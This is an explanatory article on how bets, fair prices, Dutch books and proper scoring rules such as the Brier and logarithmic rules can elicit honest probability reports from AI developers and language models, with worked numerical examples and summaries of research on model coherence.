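# How bets, scoring rules and fair prices elicit honest probabilities from AI systems and their developers

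## Probability as a fair price

Probability elicitation is the practice of asking someone how likely an event is, under conditions that give them a reason to answer truthfully. The reason is usually a payment, made through a bet, a price, or a formula that rewards the answer according to what then happens. The practice developed in statistics, economics and philosophy over the past century, and has recently been extended to AI systems and the companies that build them. The reporter states the probability, and the elicitor asks for it and sets the payment. A reporter may gain by reporting a probability higher or lower than their own, and nobody can tell from the number alone whether they have done so.

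Suppose a developer announces a 2% chance that its new model will cause a serious incident this year. Regulators, insurers and customers will act on the figure, so the developer has reasons to keep it low, though perhaps not zero, which would look careless. Some of its engineers may privately think the chance is 10%. One old test of whether the company really believes 2% is to look at the prices at which it would trade bets on the incident.

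### Tickets

A ticket is a contract that pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the model causes a serious incident before the end of the year. If the developer believes the probability is 2%, it should be glad to buy the ticket at $1 or sell it at $5, and indifferent between buying and selling at $2. The fair price is the price at which the developer is indifferent, expressed as a share of the payout, which here is 0.02. A buyer at $2 gains $98 if the incident happens and loses $2 if it does not. In general, with payout S and fair price q, the buyer gains S − qS if the event happens and loses qS if it does not.

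The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti built a theory of probability on this price in a 1937 essay, translated into English as *Foresight*. He held that a probability is one person's degree of expectation, which a fair price reveals, and he denied that objective probabilities exist.

In de Finetti's set-up, the reporter names a price and an opponent then decides who buys and who sells, so the reporter must be ready to do either at that price. A developer that believes the probability is 10% but names 2% may have to sell for $2 a ticket that it thinks is worth $10. If it names 20%, it may have to buy the ticket for $20. This deters misreporting only while the reporter cannot guess which side the opponent will take. If the developer believes 2% and knows that its opponent believes 20%, it can name 19%, expect the opponent to buy, and collect $19 for a ticket that it values at $2.

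De Finetti came to worry about this sort of game between reporter and bookmaker. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, describes how de Finetti moved in later writings to a scoring rule, a payment formula with no opponent. Berkovitz concludes that de Finetti saw the bet as an instrument for measuring belief, with errors of its own. Many readers have instead taken him to define belief as betting behaviour, but then the price could never misstate the belief, and his worry would make no sense. Berkovitz's reading seems more useful for the developer's 2%, since it lets us ask what besides belief could have moved the price.

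De Finetti also gave probabilities only to events that someone can verify. If nobody ever settles a ticket, nobody wins or loses on it, so nothing constrains its price. The developer's 2% does not yet meet this condition, because "serious incident" has no price until someone writes down what counts as one.

### Expected value and expected utility

The expected value of a bet is the sum of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. For a developer that believes 2%, buying the $100 ticket at $2 has an expected value of 0.02 × $98 − 0.98 × $2, which is zero. The price is fair in the sense that selling at $2 also has an expected value of zero. If the developer believes 10%, buying at $2 has an expected value of 0.10 × $98 − 0.90 × $2, or $8, and selling at $2 has an expected value of −$8.

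Money is not people's ultimate concern, though, and the second thousand dollars usually matters less to them than the first. Expected utility accounts for this by replacing each dollar amount with its utility, a number for how much the outcome matters to the person, and then taking the weighted sum as before. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of their dollars, and all they own is a ticket that pays $100 if a coin lands heads. The ticket's expected utility is 0.5 × 10 = 5, the same as the utility of $25 in cash. They would sell the ticket for as little as $25, and an elicitor who took that price for a probability would record 25% for an event that the owner considers 50% likely.

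One definition of belief avoids this distortion from risk aversion. Healy's *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides on eliciting beliefs, defines a belief of p as indifference between receiving a sum of money if the event occurs and receiving the same sum with a known probability p. Because the prize is the same in both offers, how steeply utility rises with money doesn't affect the comparison. The definition does assume that p stays the same whatever the size of the prize. It also assumes that the prize is worth as much if the event occurs as if it doesn't, which is doubtful for the developer. A company that faces lawsuits after an incident may need cash most then, and so pay $4 for the ticket, as a homeowner overpays for fire insurance. A company that the incident would bankrupt may see no use in winning.

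### Prices that guarantee a loss

Fair prices for related events constrain one another. Suppose a reporter puts a fair price of 0.6 on both an event and its opposite, with tickets that pay $1. An opponent can sell the reporter both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays, so the opponent pays out $1 and keeps 20 cents whatever happens. If both prices were 0.4, the opponent could buy both tickets for 80 cents and collect $1, again making 20 cents. The reporter avoids a sure loss only if the two prices add up to 1.

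Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and the example illustrates a theorem. If someone's prices violate the rules of probability (no negative prices, a price of 1 for a certainty, and prices that add for events that exclude each other), some set of bets at those prices guarantees one side a loss. Conversely, with suitable restrictions on which bets are allowed, prices that obey the rules admit no Dutch book, a property de Finetti called coherence. The result is surprising because the reporter considers each bet in a Dutch book fair, with an expected value of zero, and the loss appears only when the bets are combined.

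In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked language models for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges, one question per session. In one especially incoherent set of answers, a model gave 0.4000 for a return between one standard deviation below zero and zero, 0.3833 for a return between zero and one standard deviation above, and 0.8167 for the two ranges together. The first two sum to only 0.7833, so an arbitrageur who buys a third of a ticket on each half and sells a third of a ticket on the whole gains about 1.1 cents per dollar staked, whatever the return. The same reasoning applies to conditional probabilities. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) works out the arbitrageur's bets when a model's probability for one event, multiplied by its probability for a second event given the first, doesn't equal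 its probability for both.

The threat of a sure loss should worry a reporter less than the theorem first suggests, because the loss is only potential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the main doubts. An incoherent reporter can decline to bet, or may never meet an opponent clever enough to exploit the prices. An opponent could also take the other side of every bet and hand the reporter a sure gain, so if a possible sure loss counts against incoherence, a possible sure gain should count in its favour. The philosopher Alan Hájek answers that a sensible agent accepts favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones, which breaks the symmetry between the sure loss and the sure gain. Mathematics raises another doubt, because a reporter who sets a price below 1 on a true but unproved theorem is exposed to a sure loss, even though the evidence may make an intermediate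 price reasonable.

The argument is more useful to an elicitor as a consistency check than as a threat, though the check is limited. The developer's 2% for a serious incident this year passes as long as the developer gives 98% to a year without one. To find an inconsistency, the elicitor has to ask for more probabilities. If the developer also gave 1.5% to a first serious incident before July and 1.5% to a first one from July on, the three figures would be inconsistent, because the last two add up to 3%.

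### Two prices instead of one

The developer may well not have the single price assumed so far. It might buy the $100 ticket at $1 or less, sell it at $6 or more, and do neither at prices in between. Cedric Smith proposed a theory of this kind in 1961, replacing de Finetti's single price with a highest buying price and a lowest selling price. Researchers now usually represent a reporter with two such prices by a set of probability distributions, as *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) does in its work on licences for AI providers. When the two prices are equal, the set shrinks to one distribution, as in de Finetti's theory.

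De Finetti disliked the idea of giving a range instead of a single fair price. He and the statistician Leonard Savage built an example against it, which Vicig and Seidenfeld retell in euros in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision* (2011). A seller offers a hundred tickets on an event, priced at €1, €2 and so on up to €100, and a hundred more on its opposite at the same prices. Each winning ticket pays €100. A buyer whose single fair price is 0.63 buys the 63 cheapest tickets on the event and the 37 cheapest on its opposite, and makes €3,581 if the event happens and €981 if it does not. A buyer with a range from 0.53 to 0.73 buys only the 53 cheapest on the event and the 27 cheapest on its opposite, and makes €3,491 or €891, which is €90 less in either case.

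Vicig and Seidenfeld reply that the example gives the second buyer a short-sighted rule, under which it judges each ticket alone. The arithmetic supports them, since the ten extra tickets on each side cost €910 together and pay €1,000 whatever happens. A buyer with a range, or with no opinion at all, should take them as a package. So the example does not show that a range is a mistake.

De Finetti's other objection is harder to dismiss. He thought a range of probabilities was an unfinished measurement, which would narrow to a point if the reporter thought more or the elicitor asked more. He and Savage granted that no real person would accept every bet the theory demands. Vicig and Seidenfeld accept much of this but still defend ranges where a precise answer would take too much effort to get or be too unreliable.

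Ranges have a practical drawback, which de Finetti noticed early. If a doctor will visit a patient with probability between 0.80 and 0.95, and a visit will cure the patient with probability between 0.25 and 0.40, the probability of a visit and a cure is between 0.20 and 0.38. A developer's incident estimate is often a product of several such factors, so sincere ranges for each can produce a very wide range for the whole. If an elicitor insists on a single number, the reporter will give one, but it may be more precise than the reporter's actual belief.

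### Honest, accurate, calibrated, coherent

If the developer would in fact trade at 2%, its announcement is honest, because the report matches its belief. The estimate may still be very inaccurate, meaning that the stated probability is far from what then happens. For example, a company that never tested its model for dangerous behaviour could sincerely believe 2% while a better-informed outsider would say 20%.

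Accuracy does not imply honesty either. If a developer believes an event has a 10% chance but publishes 2%, and the event does not happen, its forecast will look better than if it had told the truth. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), and lower is better. The developer scores 0.0004, but would have scored 0.01 if it had published 10%.

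A reporter's probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the events happen, so that about one in fifty of the events given a 2% probability occurs. Calibration can't be judged from one model in one year. If fifty developers each report a 2% probability of an incident and one of them has an incident, the group is perfectly calibrated, even if anyone with access to that developer's test results could have predicted it.

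Coherence requires only that probabilities be consistent with one another. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. An elicitor can test coherence before any outcomes are known, but has to wait for outcomes to measure accuracy and calibration. Coherence can also vary much more than accuracy. Across fifteen models, the profit an arbitrageur could guarantee ranged from about 0.2% of the amount staked for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to about 20% for Mistral Small 3.2, while average Brier scores stayed between 0.197 and 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, so incoherence is a warning sign, but it is a weak guide to how wrong any particular probability is.

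A payment can secure an honest report by making the reporter lose money for misstating a belief, but it does not make the belief accurate, because it supplies no evidence. If a developer has not tested its system, even a perfectly designed payment will reliably elicit only an uninformed opinion.

### Whose belief?

All of this assumes that a company has a single belief to report, but its employees disagree. Suppose the head of product has a fair price of 1% for a serious incident and the head of safety has one of 10%. If both can trade for the company, its prices are incoherent even if each person's are coherent. An outsider can buy a $100 ticket from the head of product for $2 and sell it to the head of safety for $8, so the company loses $6 whether or not the incident happens.

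The company can prevent this by letting one desk set the price. That desk could use the chief executive's number or a weighted average of everyone's, since an average of coherent prices is also coherent. But someone has to choose the weights, and the average may be a probability that no one at the company holds. Alternatively, the company could trade only when both heads agree, which gives it a highest buying price of 1% and a lowest selling price of 10%. Vicig and Seidenfeld mention group decisions among the newer arguments for ranges. The range here does not seem to come from incomplete measurement, since more introspection by either head would not necessarily close it.

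It is unclear whether a language model's answers express beliefs. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites findings by Freedman and Toni that models' reported confidence does not satisfy the basic rules of probability. It also cites Herrmann and Levinstein, who would attribute beliefs to a model only if it met several conditions, including coherence and use, meaning that the supposed belief guides what the model does. A single stated percentage does not by itself meet either condition. Stated percentages also shift with irrelevant details in the question, which Andrews and Sarkar found could raise incoherence tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar treat coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not match any "true" belief.

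*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), however, provides decent support for treating a strong model as if it had a degree of belief, at least about yes-or-no questions like those in the study. Smolin and Wilder asked models 16 different questions about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. The researchers then tested whether one hidden number per case, inferred from some of the answers, could predict the rest. For the most capable models, it ranked pairs of answers correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time, but it did much worse for weaker models.

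It is less clear whether each model has a single belief. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason for a while, then questioned several continuations of the same reasoning, and found that the inferred belief had shifted during the reasoning. The same model can therefore give different prices for the same ticket in two conversations. The belief might belong to the underlying model, to the single conversation, or to a persona the model has adopted, and Smolin and Wilder do not claim to settle which.

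## Proper scoring rules

De Finetti came to prefer scoring rules to bets. Under a scoring rule, the elicitor publishes a formula, the reporter states a probability, and the payment depends only on that probability and the outcome. However, the most obvious formula rewards the reporter for stating a probability other than the one they believe.

Suppose the elicitor pays r dollars if the event happens and 1 − r dollars if it does not, where r is the reported probability. This looks sensible, since a developer that reports 2% collects 98 cents in a year without a serious incident and only 2 cents in a year with one. For a reporter who believes p, the expected payment is

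pr + (1 − p)(1 − r) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)r.

If p is above one half, every increase in r raises this sum, so the best report is 1. Someone who believes 0.7 expects 58 cents from an honest report and 70 cents from claiming certainty. If p is below one half, the best report is 0. A developer that believes 2% and one that believes 10% would both report zero, so a regulator could not tell them apart. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe the same fault in forecasts of a continuous quantity, where this kind of payment encourages forecasters to put too much probability on the values they think most likely.

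A scoring rule pays S(r, 1) for a report of r if the event happens and S(r, 0) if it does not. The rule is proper if, whatever the reporter believes, reporting that belief maximizes the expected payment. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected payment. Properness alone is a weak requirement, since even a flat fee meets it, as Border points out in the lecture notes *Convexity and incentive design*. A rule that pays $1 when the outcome the reporter called more likely happens is also proper, even though it pays the same for reports of 51% and 99%.

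### The Brier payment

The Brier payment is 1 minus the Brier score. It pays 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it does not. With belief p, the expected payment is

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)(1 − r²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The reporter cannot change p(1 − p). The last term is zero when r = p and reduces the expected payment otherwise, so the reporter does best only by reporting p. Someone who believes 0.7 expects a payment of 0.79 from reporting 0.7 and 0.75 from reporting 0.9. Exaggerating raises the payment from 0.91 to 0.99 if the event happens, but cuts it from 0.51 to 0.19 if it does not.

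Raising a report is like buying a small bet on the event. Moving from 0.70 to 0.71 gains about 0.006 if the event happens and loses about 0.014 if it does not, the same as buying one fiftieth of a 70-cent ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 has no reason to pay more than 70 cents for a ticket, and so no reason to raise the report above 0.70.

Glenn Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, worried about forecasters studying the scoring system instead of the weather. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2, twice the Brier score used here. In his example of ten forecasts, it rained three times and the forecaster scored 0.19. Always forecasting 30% would have scored 0.42, and always forecasting 20% would have scored 0.44.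 Brier observed that the best constant forecast is the actual frequency of rain, and that forecasters who write down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them fool only themselves. When the Bureau tried the score on six-hour rain forecasts, some people criticized it because they were disillusioned by how seldom anyone could predict rain with confidence.

A small adjustment can make a proper scoring rule improper. Meteorologists often convert scores into skill scores, which measure how much of the gap between a reference forecast and a perfect one the forecaster has closed. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. Suppose the reference forecast for a serious incident is 2%, and an elicitor pays the developer by its skill score for a single year. The skill score divides the developer's error by the reference forecast's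 error, which is tiny in a year without an incident, so even a small error by the developer is then heavily penalized. A developer that believes the probability is 10% maximizes its expected payment by reporting less than 0.01%. The advantage of misreporting fades as the number of independent forecasts grows, but a company that gives one figure a year makes too few forecasts for that to help.

### Rare events and the logarithmic rule

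The logarithmic rule pays ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it does not. Neither amount is positive, so an elicitor who wants volunteers would add a fixed fee, which does not change the best report. The expected payment p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r) has slope (p − r)/[r(1 − r)] in r. The expected payment therefore rises until r reaches p and then falls, so this rule is strictly proper too. With a belief of 0.7, the expected payment is −0.611 for an honest report and −0.765 for a report of 0.9.

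A third well-known rule, the spherical rule, divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(r² + (1 − r)²). The three rules use different scales, so the penalties in this table can be compared only within a row.

| Rule | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it does not | Expected cost of reporting 42% when the belief is 50% | Expected cost of reporting 2% when the belief is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
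| Brier | 1 − (1 − r)² | 1 − r² | 0.0064 | 0.0064 |
| Logarithmic | ln r | ln(1 − r) | 0.0130 | 0.0843 |
| Spherical | r/√(r² + (1 − r)²) | (1 − r)/√(r² + (1 − r)²) | 0.0089 | 0.0037 |

The Brier rule penalizes a misreport of eight percentage points equally anywhere on the scale. The logarithmic rule penalizes it over six times as much near zero as in the middle, and the spherical rule less than half as much. The difference grows for very rare events. Say a developer believes that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100 but reports 1 in 10,000. The Brier penalty is about the same as for reporting 49% instead of 50%, while the logarithmic penalty is about the same as for reporting 37% instead of 50%. For someone who has to plan for catastrophes, the logarithmic penalty seems much closer to the harm done by the misreport.

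As r approaches zero, ln r falls without bound, so a developer that reports zero and then has an incident owes an infinite logarithmic penalty. No company can pay that, and a cap on its losses can make a dishonest report its best choice. Suppose bankruptcy limits the penalty to 4.605, the penalty for a report of 1%. A developer that believes 2% then expects to lose 0.098 by being honest and only 0.092 by reporting zero, so it reports zero. A better fix is to accept only reports within a fixed range, for example 1% to 99%. The largest loss is then known in advance, and a developer with a more extreme belief reports the nearest limit.

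With three or more possible outcomes, the rules differ in another way. Suppose two forecasters each gave 50% to the outcome that occurred, "no incident". One put the other 50% on "minor incident", and the other split it evenly between "minor" and "serious". The logarithmic rule gives them the same score, because it depends only on the probability of the outcome that occurred. Brier's original score, where lower is better, is 0.50 for the first forecaster and 0.375 for the second. Border sets an exercise to prove that no other proper rule shares this property of the logarithmic rule, apart from versions of it that are rescaled or have added constants. Gneiting and Raftery report a disagreement over whether the property is desirable. The statistician José Bernardo thought that only the probability given to the true outcome should count, while atmospheric scientists wanted credit for near misses.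 For a quantity such as the dollar cost of an incident, the continuous ranked probability score gives that credit by adding up the Brier scores for "will the cost be below x?" at every x.

### Every proper rule comes from a convex curve

All of these rules come from one construction on a graph, with the reporter's belief p, from 0 to 1, on the horizontal axis and the expected payment on the vertical axis. Each report r fixes two payments, S(r, 0) if the event does not happen and S(r, 1) if it does. A straight line joins S(r, 0) at p = 0 to S(r, 1) at p = 1. The height of the line at p is the payment that someone with belief p expects from reporting r.

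The reporter wants the line that is highest at their own belief p, and G(p) is the height of that line at p. As p increases, the reporter switches to lines with larger slopes, so the curve G is convex, meaning it bends only upwards. If the rule is proper, the line for report r is among the highest at p = r, so it touches the curve there. It never rises above the curve elsewhere, so it is tangent to the curve at r.

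The construction also runs backwards. Take any convex curve G, draw its tangent at r, and read off the heights where the tangent meets the two edges:

S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r)

S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r)

Here G′(r) is the slope at r. These payments are always proper, because a tangent to a convex curve never rises above it. A forecaster who believes p but reports r loses, in expectation, the vertical gap at p between the curve and the tangent at r. The Brier rule comes from G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p), which at 0.7 has height 0.79 and slope 0.4. Its tangent there meets the left edge of the graph at 0.51 and the right edge at 0.91, the two payments found earlier. A rule is strictly proper if its curve has no straight stretch. On a straight stretch, all reports share one tangent and so earn the same. Under the failed rule, which pays r or 1 − r, the lines for all reports cross in the middle of the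 graph. At a belief of 0.7, the line for a report of 0.7 is below the line for a report of 1.

The computer scientist John McCarthy stated this result without proof in 1956. Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, generalised it using convex analysis, and Leonard Savage built a theory of subjective probability around it, also in 1971. The 2025 review *Proper scoring rules for estimation* credits Gneiting and Raftery with the complete characterisation. The mathematics is fairly simple, and Wang and Yu (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*, prove both directions on a slide or two, using essentially the tangent argument above.

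The statistician Mark Schervish described the same rules in terms of tickets that pay $1 if the event happens, sold at every price q between 0 and 1. A report of r commits the reporter to buy all the tickets priced below r. If the event happens, the reporter misses a profit of 1 − q on each ticket priced above r. If it does not, the reporter loses q on each ticket priced below r. Given some continuity conditions, a proper rule pays a fixed amount minus these missed profits or losses, with some weight on each price, so a randomly drawn price can replace a formula. The weight at q is G″(q), the curvature of G. The Brier rule weights all prices equally. The logarithmic rule gives price q a weight of 1/[q(1 − q)], which explains its severity near 0 and 1.

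An elicitor can choose the weights to suit a decision. If a regulator will require extra safeguards whenever the probability of an incident exceeds 5%, reports near 5% matter most, and a rule can put most of its weight there. Wang and Yu show that any such decision defines a proper scoring rule. The reporter states a probability, and the elicitor takes the action that would be best if that probability were correct and pays the reporter the resulting value.

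### Small lies cost very little

When a developer misreports its probability under the Brier rule, its expected loss is the square of the error times the most the rule can pay. If the rule can pay up to $1 million, misreporting by 0.05 costs the developer $2,500 in expectation, and misreporting by 0.01 costs it $100. Announcing 0.02 when it believes 0.10 costs it only $6,400.

This doesn't matter to a reporter who cares only about the payment, since even $100 is a reason to be honest. But a developer usually cares about other things too. Suppose each percentage point it takes off its published figure is worth $1,000 in extra sales or cheaper insurance. If it believes 10%, its best report is 5%, which brings in $5,000 and costs $2,500. In general, if lowering the report is worth b dollars per unit of probability and the stake is K dollars, the best report is p − b/(2K), or zero if that is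 negative. Even a small outside motive therefore changes the report. To reduce the understatement in this example to half a point, the elicitor would have to raise the stake to $10 million. This also assumes that the developer can't influence whether the incident happens or how anyone records it.

Under other smooth rules, too, a small error e costs only about ½G″(p)e², because a tangent leaves its curve slowly near the point of contact. The elicitor can increase the curvature in one place only by reducing it elsewhere. If payments must stay between 0 and 1, Schervish's formula limits the total weight over all prices to 2, and the Brier rule already uses all of it. Suppose a developer believes 10% and reports 2%. This costs it 0.64% of the stake under the Brier rule, but can cost about 3.4% under a rule that spreads its weight evenly over probabilities below 10% and puts none above. The second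 rule pays the same for a report of 20% as for one of 90%, but that seems a good trade for an annual incident probability. The statistician Robert Winkler argued for asymmetric rules in the 1990s, saying that symmetric ones do not always reward forecasting skill properly.

### Paying for effort

A scoring rule's payment can make it worthwhile for a developer to collect evidence before reporting, but the payment may be too small to cover the cost. Suppose that a developer assigns an event a 10% probability, and that tests would move its estimate to either 2% or 18%, with equal chances. Under the Brier rule with a $1 million stake, it expects $910,000 if it reports 10% without testing, and $916,400 if it runs the tests and reports its new estimate. The tests are worth $6,400 to it, so if they cost $20,000 it will skip them and honestly report 10%. In general, the expected gain from information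 is the average of G over the beliefs the tests might produce, minus G at the present belief. Because G is convex, this gain is never negative, but it can be tiny where G is nearly linear.

In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) looked for the proper rule that maximises this gain while keeping every payment between zero and a fixed maximum. For a single yes-or-no event, the best rule has a V-shaped curve whose two straight lines meet at the reporter's starting belief, so all its weight is at that point. Such a rule could pay the developer $1 million if it reports more than 10% and an incident happens, about $111,000 if it reports 10% or less and no incident happens, and nothing otherwise. The developer expects $100,000 without tests, whichever side it picks, and about $144,000 with them, so the $20,000 programme is now worth running. The rule also costs the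 elicitor far less on average than the Brier payment. However, it pays most in a year with an incident, which is dangerous because the developer could cause one.

Li and colleagues show that if the best possible rule makes the evidence worth a fraction c of the stake, the Brier rule may make it worth only c². For example, a study that moves a belief from 50% to either 40% or 60% is worth a tenth of the stake under the V-shaped rule and a hundredth under the Brier rule.

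The V-shaped rule strengthens the incentive to run tests by giving up the incentive to report an exact probability. The developer's report affects its payment only by being above or below 10%, so reports of 11% and 90% earn the same. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a little of a strictly proper rule restores a reason to report the exact number, but a little of the Brier rule gives an even weaker incentive than the full Brier rule. The elicitor must also know the developer's starting belief, because that is where the kink has to go. If the kink were at 30%, tests that move the developer's belief from 10% to either 2% or 18% would never carry it past the kink, so the developer would gain nothing by running them.

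When the elicitor doesn't know the starting belief, the Brier rule looks better. Li and colleagues prove that no single rule can then guarantee more than a fixed multiple of c², and that the Brier rule's guarantee is at least 1/32 of the best available. This guarantee is weak, but it means that much of the shortfall comes from not knowing the starting belief rather than from a poor choice of formula. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) identifies situations in which the Brier rule or the logarithmic rule is optimal, depending on what the elicitor knows about the evidence the reporter might collect.

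These results treat effort as a single decision, whether to run the tests, but real investigation usually comes in steps. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, study a reporter who must state the chance that a biased coin will land heads, and who can first flip it as often as they like at a fixed cost per flip. The reporter starts out considering every bias equally likely, so after k heads in n flips they put the chance of heads at (k + 1)/(n + 2). The value of another flip shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n², so eventually another flip is not worth its cost. When flips are cheap, the average error that remains is proportional to the fourth root of the cost of a flip. Multiplying all the payments by a constant has the same effect as dividing the cost of a flip by that constant, so an elicitor who wants to halve the error has to pay sixteen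 times as much.

By comparison, the choice among the familiar rules makes little difference. Neyman and colleagues derive an index that predicts the average error under each rule, and find the rule that minimises it. For the same average payment, the predicted error is about 7% lower under the logarithmic rule than under the Brier rule, and about 6% higher under the spherical rule. A V-shaped rule would work badly for this reporter, because further flips earn almost nothing once their belief is clearly on one side of the kink. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023), which also models effort spread over time, finds that a V-shaped rule gets the most effort in a setting it calls perfect learning. In a setting with a single informative signal, it finds that the best rule may have another shape.

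A developer might also have to report on many hazards at once. If the elicitor scores each forecast and pays the average, the developer may have almost no incentive to investigate. Suppose there are twenty hazards, each with a starting probability of 50%, and an investigation of all twenty has a 5% chance of settling any given one. With V-shaped scores, paying the average makes the investigation worth 2.5% of the stake. Li and colleagues propose letting the reporter choose, after investigating, which single forecast will count. The chance of settling at least one hazard is 64%, so the investigation is then worth 32% of the stake. But the developer might investigate one easy hazard and ignore the rest. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) considers reporters who can choose how many tasks to work on, and proposes threshold rules, which pay only if the reporter gets enough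 tasks right.

These calculations all assume that the reporter cares only about the expected payment. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) replaces the expected payment with the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed sum the reporter would accept instead of the gamble. A risk-averse developer runs the tests only if they raise that sum by more than they cost. The developer's attitude to risk can also change what it reports after the tests, so a scoring rule must account for that attitude even to elicit a belief the developer already has.

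## Random prices and the reporter's attitude to risk

Most people find it easier to say what they would pay for a ticket than to choose a number under a formula such as 1 − (1 − r)², but an elicitor who trades at the price they name will get a misleading answer. Suppose the elicitor holds a ticket that pays $1 if a serious incident happens. The developer names a price, and the elicitor sells at that price if it meets a secret minimum, which is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $1. A developer that thinks an incident has a 10% chance gains nothing by naming 10 cents, because it would pay exactly what it thinks the ticket is worth. If it names a lower price r, it gains 0.10 − r with probability r, so its best price is 5 cents. If the developer owns the ticket instead, and the elicitor buys at the named price unless it exceeds a secret maximum drawn the same way, the developer gains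 r − 0.10 with probability 1 − r, so its best price is 55 cents. The elicitor would therefore record the same belief as 5% or 55%, depending on who owned the ticket.

### Drawing the price at random

The developer shades its price because the price it states determines how much money is paid. In 1964 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a method that removes this incentive. The reporter states r, and the elicitor then draws a price x at random between 0 and 1. If r is at least x, the reporter buys the ticket at x. Otherwise there is no trade. The report determines whether the reporter buys, but not the price.

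A developer that believes 10% but reports 30% has to buy whenever x falls between 10 and 30 cents, and overpays every time. If it reports 2%, it misses tickets priced between 2 and 10 cents that it would have been glad to buy. With belief p, buying at x has an expected value of p − x, and the developer buys at every price up to r. If all prices are equally likely, its expected gain is

∫₀ʳ (p − x) dx = pr − r²/2 = p²/2 − (r − p)²/2,

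which is highest when r = p. Averaged over the draws, the developer receives half the Brier payment if the incident happens, and 50 cents less than half the Brier payment if it does not. The 50 cents does not depend on the report, so both schemes reward the same answer, but the random price penalizes a misreport half as heavily.

The developer also has to trust that x doesn't depend on its report, r. An elicitor who could choose x after seeing r would set it equal to r, and the developer would again pay the price it reported. The elicitor should fix x before the report, for example in a sealed envelope, or let a third party draw it.

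### What risk aversion changes

So far the reporter has cared only about expected dollars. Consider instead a person with square-root utility, no other money and a belief of 0.8, who receives the Brier payment in dollars. An honest report pays 96 cents if the event happens and 36 cents if it does not. The expected utility of reporting r is

0.8√(1 − (1 − r)²) + 0.2√(1 − r²),

which is highest at about r = 0.74. That report pays 93 cents or 45 cents. It costs the person less than half a cent on average, and in return the two payments are closer together.

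Risk aversion pulls reports towards one half under the Brier payment, because a report of 0.5 pays 75 cents whatever happens. Under the random price it pulls them towards zero, because every purchase is a gamble. Someone with square-root utility, a dollar in savings and a belief of 10% would report about 12% under the Brier payment and about 8% under the random price. An elicitor can't correct either figure without knowing the person's attitude to risk.

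Savage suggested keeping the payments small, since utility is nearly linear over small sums. But people in laboratory experiments often act risk-averse even over a few dollars, and a tiny payment does not outweigh a developer's commercial reasons to misreport. Theo Offerman and colleagues proposed in 2009 that the elicitor first ask about events with known probabilities, measure how far the reporter's answers differ from those probabilities, and correct the later answers accordingly. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, object that this takes an extra stage, and that the reporter's attitude to risk may differ between the two stages.

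### Paying in chances of a prize

The elicitor can avoid the problem by offering a single prize and letting the report affect only the chance of winning it. If the reporter wins with probability W, their expected utility is

u(nothing) + W × [u(prize) − u(nothing)].

The bracket is positive for anyone who prefers the prize to nothing, and the report does not change it. Every such reporter therefore wants W to be as large as possible, whatever their attitude to risk. The elicitor could therefore use the method with a company or an AI system without knowing the shape of its utility function, if it has one. Healy traces the idea back through Cedric Smith's 1961 paper to Savage's work in 1954.

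The economist Edi Karni combined the lottery with a random price in 2009. The elicitor draws x between 0 and 1. If x is at most r, the reporter gets a ticket that pays the prize if the event happens. If x is greater than r, the reporter gets a lottery that pays the same prize with probability x. The overall chance of winning is

pr + ∫ᵣ¹ x dx = pr + (1 − r²)/2.

This is the expected gain from the random-price purchase plus one half, so it is also highest when r = p. A developer that believes the probability is 10% wins with probability 50.5% if it reports that honestly and 50.18% if it reports 2%. David Grether (1981) and Charles Holt (2007) had each suggested the same mechanism less formally.

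Hossain and Okui's binarized scoring rule turns the Brier payment into a chance of winning a prize. The elicitor computes the reporter's squared error, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and awards the prize if the error is smaller than the number. A Brier payment of 96 cents becomes a 96% chance of the prize. The method also works for quantities other than probabilities. To elicit the reporter's median estimate of an incident's cost, for example, the elicitor can use the absolute error instead of the squared error and draw the random number from a range wide enough to cover any possible error. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance*, show that the elicitor can rescale any proper scoring rule with bounded payments to run from 0 to 1 and use the result as the probability of the larger of two rewards. The logarithmic rule doesn't qualify unless the elicitor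 limits how extreme a report can be.

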